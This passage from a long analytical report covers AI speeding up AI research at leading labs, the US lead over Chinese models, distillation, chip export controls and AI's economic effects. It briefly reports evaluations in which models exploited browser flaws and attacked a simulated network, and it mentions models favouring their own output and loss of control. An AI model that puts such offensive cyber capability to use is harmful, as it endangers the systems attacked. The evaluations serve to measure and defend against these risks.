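The surviving evidence has several weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones, so part of it may have been catching up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR warns that its baseline period may have been unusually slow.

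Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left in. That is a fair answer, but readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. Even Ord's figure of 1.4 would be an acceleration, though a much smaller one.

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

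In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was partly evaluating its own work. In November, the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it defines as two years of progress in one year. It said it based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

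### Mixed reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows AI agents getting better at research without taking it over. Their estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

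OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, a team with agents and 60% of its staff would produce as much as a full team without agents, so agents would multiply output by about 1.7 (1/0.6). The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4 (1/0.7). Both figures rest on guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they are much closer to METR's estimate than to the twelvefold gains in Anthropic's polls. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that busier researchers don't prove that science is moving faster.

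Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

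Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, to mean any AI that helps build AI. Something may also have changed between October and late November. An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so for now Google DeepMind counts as a leading laboratory where AI writes most of the code but the pace has not clearly changed.

### Why code grows faster than progress

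Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, and engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But progress at the company only about doubled. As with the software developers in the study Narayanan and Kapoor cite, code is only part of the work.

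Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 50 writing code, 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 30 waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 20 + 30 = 55 days, about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding alone could at most double its speed. To finish the project ten times faster, in ten days, AI would also have to shorten both the thinking and the waiting.

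The effect on the models may be even smaller. If half of their improvement comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, a 1.8-fold speed-up in algorithmic research raises the overall pace only 1.4-fold. All these shares are invented, and the true ones differ between laboratories. AI could also ease the bottlenecks, for instance by picking better experiments or making them run on fewer chips.

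A reply to an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if coding were half the work and research needed code in fixed proportion to everything else, the amount of code could at most double, however fast AI wrote it. A 45-fold increase in code therefore suggests that engineers are using AI to write code for things they would once have skipped, such as extra tools or ideas with a low chance of success. Some of this extra work is useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people found very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

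METR has also tested whether agents can make discoveries efficiently, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 worth of labor on each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The best agents were competitive with people at small budgets, but above about $3,300 people achieved more for the money. Both models are older than the ones behind METR's findings at Anthropic. Volunteers had also already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, so few easy gains remained.

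### Strong on tests, weaker on judgment

If judgment is one of the bottlenecks, AI's uneven improvement matters. Even on benchmarks, a single score hides large differences. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on an index from the research group Epoch AI, but Lee found that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded its work against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas,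 settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious flaw in a system meant to improve itself by judging its own results.

When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their lag on these tasks may not last.

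Models also remain unreliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

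An occasional error does little harm if someone is checking the work, but it matters more over many unsupervised steps. An AI that is 98% reliable at each step would finish a 50-step project without an error only 36% of the time, unless it catches its own mistakes. AI has still solved famous open problems in mathematics and found flaws in cryptography, where a failed attempt wastes little and a correct answer is easy to confirm. The same is true of much of AI research, though probably not of choosing what to research.

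### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of slow AI progress have been inaccurate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

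The missed forecasts are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is about to stall. They are weaker evidence about a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI. The forecasts mostly cover the same period of fast progress, so many of the misses are not independent, and a forecaster can be right about test scores and revenue but wrong about whether AI can take over research.

Forecasters revised their forecasts again after METR's report on Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks AI that fully automates AI research is possible in 2027 but less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat it as the default outcome. These forecasters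 were reacting to the same heavily redacted document, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the document itself.

### What would show a self-sustaining loop

AI progress is very fast and faster than it was before 2024, and AI now makes a real contribution to research at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's pace has probably risen again since late 2025, though this is less certain. Nobody has shown that the acceleration will sustain itself.

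Whether AI progress speeds up depends on how much each advance speeds up research and how much harder the next advance is. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and every advance doubles the speed of research. If each advance needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third less than seven, so progress keeps speeding up. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down even though research speed doubles every time. The two cases look the same after the first doubling, which is about where Anthropic seems to be.

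More measurements could separate these explanations. If METR returned to Anthropic in 2027 and found progress at three or four times the old pace, again without faster growth in computing power, a loop would be much more likely, especially if the same pattern appeared at a second laboratory. In the public data, the doubling time on a fixed set of tasks would have to fall below three months and keep falling to suggest a loop. A return to seven months as spending levels off would be evidence against one. Signs of better judgment in AI would include AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff want to use, and agents that beat people in the training contest at budgets far above $3,300.

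The most telling comparison may be between the share of research that AI leads and the speed of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. If that happens and progress is still only twice as fast as before, something other than research labor is limiting it, perhaps chips. If progress is four or eight times as fast, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is probably real. Governments would need the companies' internal data to tell which is happening, and Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

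## Can a lead over China be kept, and is China racing?

Faster AI progress shifts the balance of power only if the leading country can keep its lead. At the end of 2026, American companies have the strongest models. Estimates of how far behind the best Chinese models are range from two or three months, in The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, to about nine months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

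The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) used the models' right and wrong answers to estimate both each model's ability and each question's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 has an estimated 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, has an even chance of solving.

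DeepSeek's own results suggest a gap of about two months. Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public mathematics contest. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting code in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad.

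CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found much the same pattern. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally training their models to do well on the public tests. One exception is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June. It beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on an exam in office work that came out too late for Zhipu to have trained on it.

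Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap may have narrowed since. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average. This compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

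The lowest estimates mostly came after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model ranked third in the world on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

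In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 2.9 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 6.1 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at coding. Epoch's index gives more credit for hard problems, including research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model.

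The gap also depends on when it is measured, because each country's best score jumps when companies release new models. A gap measured days after a big Chinese release will look small. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

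Some of the most alarming estimates of the gap are percentages, which can't be converted into months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index judged that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October because a new DeepSeek model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for Anthropic's. A single test can also understate the gap. For example, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 were level on that mathematics contest, but CAISI found a large gap between them overall.

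More recent figures suggest that the gap has widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It says the gap could reach nine months. Part of the change comes from tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months as if it described AI in general, but that estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cyber abilities.

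Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the lead over China in released models at the end of 2026. The low end fits coding better, and the high end fits unfamiliar problems.

These estimates all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government would rather know how long China will take to reach today's American level. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The faster trends at Moonshot and Zhipu implied just under nine months. Unreleased models add to the lead. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

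### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how much AI improves in a month. METR estimates that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle measured by how long they take people, doubles every 3.6 months. If a follower is on the same path but later, a seven-month lead makes the leader's time horizon roughly 2^(7/3.6), or 3.9, times as long as the follower's, and a three-month lead makes it about 1.8 times as long. When the leader's AI can handle 27-hour tasks, a follower seven months behind can handle seven-hour tasks, and one three months behind can handle 15-hour tasks.

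| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.9 times | 15 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

The same lag matters more as AI progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now".

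But the lag may not stay fixed. A follower can also use AI to speed up its research, and if its lag halves whenever the doubling time halves, it is no worse off. A lag of 3.5 months with a doubling time of 1.8 months still puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3.9. The lag is more likely to stay fixed if it comes from work that AI cannot easily speed up, such as building chip factories.

Longer tasks matter most to a rival when they include something it could not do before. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI, tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, the most severe kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did so with none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached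 step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, but many real networks are weak too. A June report from CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A lead of several months gives defenders that long to fix the weaknesses the newest models can exploit before Chinese models can exploit them too.

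A lead can also give companies time to work on safety. Dario Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China keeps going at the old pace. China gains half a month every month, so the lead lasts 14 months. The lead would last longer if China's progress depends on copying American models, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy.

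### Routes to catching up

The most disputed way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

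Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation has helped. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025, even though American labs had more computing power, and scaling01 suspects that large-scale distillation began around then. scaling01 also lists more innocent explanations. Following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown which directions work, and Chinese labs may have trained specifically for the skills that popular indexes measure.

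Distillation works only on a model that the copier can use, so companies can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning or keeping the model to themselves. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

Theft could get around these defenses. Anyone who stole a model's weights would have the finished model, even if the company had never released it, but would still need enough chips to run it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States also prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

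Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan describes how DeepSeek found a more efficient version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the parts of a text to one another. Zhipu and other Chinese labs adopted DeepSeek's version. Moonshot developed a different one that can handle very long texts with much less computing power and memory.

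Open weights help such ideas spread, because a rival can download a model, then inspect, run and modify it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open weights help everyone behind both countries more than they help China catch up with the United States. Once the Chinese company Moonshot publishes a model's weights, any government or company with enough hardware can run it. The American lead over the rest of the world can therefore shrink even if the lead over China does not.

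### What holds China back

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks China's main limit is its supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps a country run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

China's advantages in talent and data also look smaller on closer inspection. Of 100 "Chinese-origin" researchers (Qian's term for those born or educated in China) who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and give researchers less computing power to test ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

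China's supply of raw data matters less than it did because more training now happens after a model has learned from general text. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this later stage, called post-training, will grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialized data, such as problems with checkable answers, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

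The chip shortage also limits how widely China can use its models. A country with equally good AI but a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many copies. Chinese models often also need more computing for each answer. In a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and colleagues, a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) as an OpenAI model to get basically the same result. Benchmark scores don't measure these differences, so a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in how much work each country can get from AI.

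### Have chip controls worked?

Biden administration officials hoped that restricting China's access to chips would keep it from reaching AGI first. Transformer traces this policy to three ideas that had become popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to get it would gain lasting dominance.

Critics think the controls are failing. The contributor to The Cipher Brief notes that the American lead, once thought to be more than a year, has shrunk despite strict controls. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies are getting better at adapting models to the hardware available in China, which would weaken the controls further. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

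Supporters reply that China would be closer still without the controls. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, treats distillation as a sign that the controls are hurting China, since Chinese developers use it partly to make up for a shortage of computing power. It also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders, who argue that selling H200 chips to China threatens a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie would also restrict the machines that make chips, because this would limit China's own chip production for years.

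A partial test came in autumn 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had been using them in data centers elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu then reportedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to chips, while data centers in the region were left with spare capacity.

Neither side has good evidence about the overall effect of export controls. If the gap shrinks under the controls, they may still have worked, because nobody knows how small it would have been without them. The gap was wider in November, but the controls may not explain that, since American companies had also released stronger models and tightened their defenses against distillation. The delay at Zhipu is better evidence because it links the loss of chips to a particular schedule, but it concerns one company and comes from press reports.

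The controls probably do more to limit how many model copies and large experiments China can run than to stop a good lab from building one excellent model. This would make them more valuable in a long contest over who uses AI most than in a race to a single breakthrough. In the longer term, as Sullivan and Feldman warned, they may also encourage China to develop a chip industry that would make them useless.

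### What China says it wants

China's ability to keep up does not show what it is trying to do. The heads of several Chinese labs talk openly about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match the then-current American frontier by early 2027, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie answered that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, interpreted this as a forecast that China would get there by the end of the year. Chinese executives, like American ones, have commercial reasons to sound ambitious.

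The government's main AI program is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025 in its "Opinions on Deeply Implementing the 'AI+' Action". The plan aims to spread AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the plan goes beyond adoption. It says Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs so that it can control general intelligence, and wide adoption so that AI earns money and supports the party's legitimacy. It says state institutions, elite labs and companies are working together toward both goals.

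One difficulty with this reading is that the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". *Does China care about AGI?*, from the newsletter High Capacity, looks at official documents such as the city of Beijing's measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. These documents discuss computing power, data, models and applications, much as any document on ordinary AI would, and do not describe a radical transformation of society. The term's appearance in a government plan is therefore weak evidence that officials want AGI in the Silicon Valley sense.

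Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that most Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of government policy and partly because of what the industry lacks. It compares them with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. American Affairs suggests that Americans should consider whether China emphasizes applications by sincere choice rather than because it cannot reach the frontier. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys disagree about which country has adopted AI more widely, so it is uncertain whether China's emphasis on applications has worked.

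China's work on robots could be a sign that it is focused on applications, such as factory automation, or that it is pursuing AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* treats AI that acts in the physical world as a possible path to AGI, and an earlier CSET study of Chinese scientific papers supported China's public claim to be working toward AGI. If Chinese scientists expect to get there partly through robots, anyone looking only at large language models will underestimate their ambition.

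CNAS considers several interpretations of China's behavior and concludes that no single one is enough. It describes China's approach as a messy, still-developing mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This account seems the most plausible for now because it fits both a government that writes mostly about applications and labs whose founders want to build AGI.

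### Telling adoption from a quiet race

The chip shortage makes it hard to tell whether China wants to race or cares mainly about adoption. In either case, a country without enough chips would probably make its models efficient, give them away to win users and concentrate on applications. China's present behavior is therefore little evidence of what it would do with as many chips as the United States.

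If China got more chips, through American sales or from its own factories, how it used them would help show whether it was racing. If most went to serving customers, hospitals and factories, that would support the view that China is focused on adoption. If they went to a few huge training runs and automated AI research, especially while paying customers went short, a quiet race would be more likely. Satellite images might show where a large data center was but not what it was computing, so a foreign government would also need information from inside the companies.

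Moonshot's plan to publish Kimi K3 fits poorly with an attempt to gain a secret, decisive lead. But a company that is behind gives away less by publishing than a leader would, so continued openness is only weak evidence of peaceful aims. If several Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models at about the same time, that would be stronger evidence that China is racing, particularly if the state also pooled their chips and researchers in one program.

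China's response to an American breakthrough would also be informative, but it might come too late to be very useful. If Sullivan and Feldman are right that an American success would set China racing, the view that China is prioritizing AI adoption could be correct today and still poorly predict what China would do in a crisis. CNAS wants the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which could reveal such a change sooner than official speeches would.

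## Does better AI turn into national wealth and military power?

A country that leads in AI gains an advantage over its rivals only if the AI makes it richer, better armed or more influential than they are. CNAS argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which CNAS thinks will sometimes be unworkable.

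It lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

The country leading in AI could easily suffer if it lost control of its own AI, or if voters who lost their jobs turned on the government. It might end up weaker than a rival with worse models.

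There is little evidence on whether AI helps states influence people, and much more on whether it adds to their wealth and military force. The political scientist Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any message, however well an AI words it, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspect foreign AI propaganda may even resist harder. That seems right about single messages, but a country whose AI systems answer most of the world's questions would have influence without needing any one message to be that persuasive.

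### What AI has done for the American economy so far

The United States is spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and their equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumes that three-quarters of the extra money went to imports, which do not add to GDP. The buildout has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%, because shareholders spend some of their gains.

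Economists' estimates of AI's share of American economic growth in 2025 ranged from 92% to roughly zero, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Imports also explain this wide range, because the low estimates subtract the foreign chips and other parts used in American data centers.

All these figures measure spending, which is weak evidence of whether AI lets people produce more. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar view. It finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that,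 once adjusted for the business cycle, the rise no longer looks like a technology boom.

This is good evidence that AI has not yet changed the economic balance between states, but weaker evidence about the next ten years. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strongest current models came out, and they still expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

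GDP also leaves out part of what matters for national power. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but the country that bought it can use it to run AI for a hospital, a bank or an intelligence agency.

### How long it takes to pull away

Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow at continuous rates g₁ and g₂, where g₁ is larger. After t years, the ratio between them is e^((g₁ − g₂)t), so the faster-growing economy becomes ten times as large after ln 10 ÷ (g₁ − g₂) years. At 10% against 3%, that takes 2.303 ÷ 0.07, or about 33 years. At 30% against 3%, it takes about 8.5 years. The 30% case roughly matches the outcome in Situational Awareness, where Aschenbrenner writes that growth in the tens of percent would leave rivals far behind within a decade at most.

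More moderate forecasts imply a much slower change. A RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If one of two equally large economies kept that edge for all 20 years and the other gained nothing, the first would end up about 2.1 times as large. That gap would matter a great deal, but many pairs of rivals already differ by more.

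All three calculations assume that the slower country keeps growing slowly for years while the faster one demonstrates what the technology can do. The slower country might instead adopt the same technology later and follow the same growth path. The leader's advantage would then depend on how much its economy grows during the lag. If both countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays constant.

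| Growth of both economies | Leader's size with a seven-month lag | Leader's size with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.02 times the follower's | 1.03 times |
| 10% a year | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
| 30% a year | 1.19 times | 1.35 times |
| 100% a year | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Doubling every month | 128 times | 4,096 times |

Even if both economies grew 30% a year, which no large country has ever sustained, a follower seven months behind would be only 16% smaller than the leader. A fixed lag produces an ever-wider percentage gap only if the growth rate keeps rising in both countries, with the follower always behind.

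### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He thinks growth might accelerate because AGI and capable robots would let an economy use its output to make more workers, which it can't simply do today. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to make still more workers. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

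In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output follows Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one country starts at size 2 and initially grows at 6% a year, while another starts at size 1 and initially grows at 3%, so k is 0.03. After ten years the first has reached 5 and the second 1.43, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 3.5. After 15 years the first is at 20 and the second at 1.82, a ratio of 11. The formula gives the first country infinite output before year 17, which is impossible, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

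The model also ignores trade between countries. Davidson points out that countries do trade, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world GDP, and the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind.

He thinks the United States might get there. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Since a quarter of the total can't grow eightfold, the calculation multiplies the ratio of the American economy to everyone else's, going from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, or 73%.) The United States and its allies together already account for more than half of world GDP.

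Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, the United States could not easily replace the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers depend on. Davidson replies that an economy growing very fast could take a large loss and recover quickly.

Davidson is much less confident that the leader could stop the technology from spreading. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and American companies would want to sell them the results. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI might earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have those robots, and might also have the next generation that they build. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies for years. Davidson concludes that the leader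 could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the spread. He thinks this would most likely involve the United States and its allies forming a bloc and extending today's chip controls.

His second route is to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy could make a temporary lead permanent. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, particularly if other countries saw what it was doing.

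In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models when a lead in AI lasts. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the lead either shrinks because of imitation and the slow pace of new investment, or feedback is strong enough for even a modest lead to keep growing.

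A country that uses AI widely collects data that makes the AI better, and it can spend the profits on more chips, so the feedback can occur even if AI doesn't improve itself. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or avoid this kind of divergence if it acts while the gap is small, but that an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it has started.

However, his assumptions make it easier for a country to turn better AI into wealth. He assumes that AGI can fully replace human labor, that countries can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems in much the same areas to slow AI down. The simulations therefore show that a lasting economic lead is possible, but not how likely it is.

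### A hardened network, broken for $168
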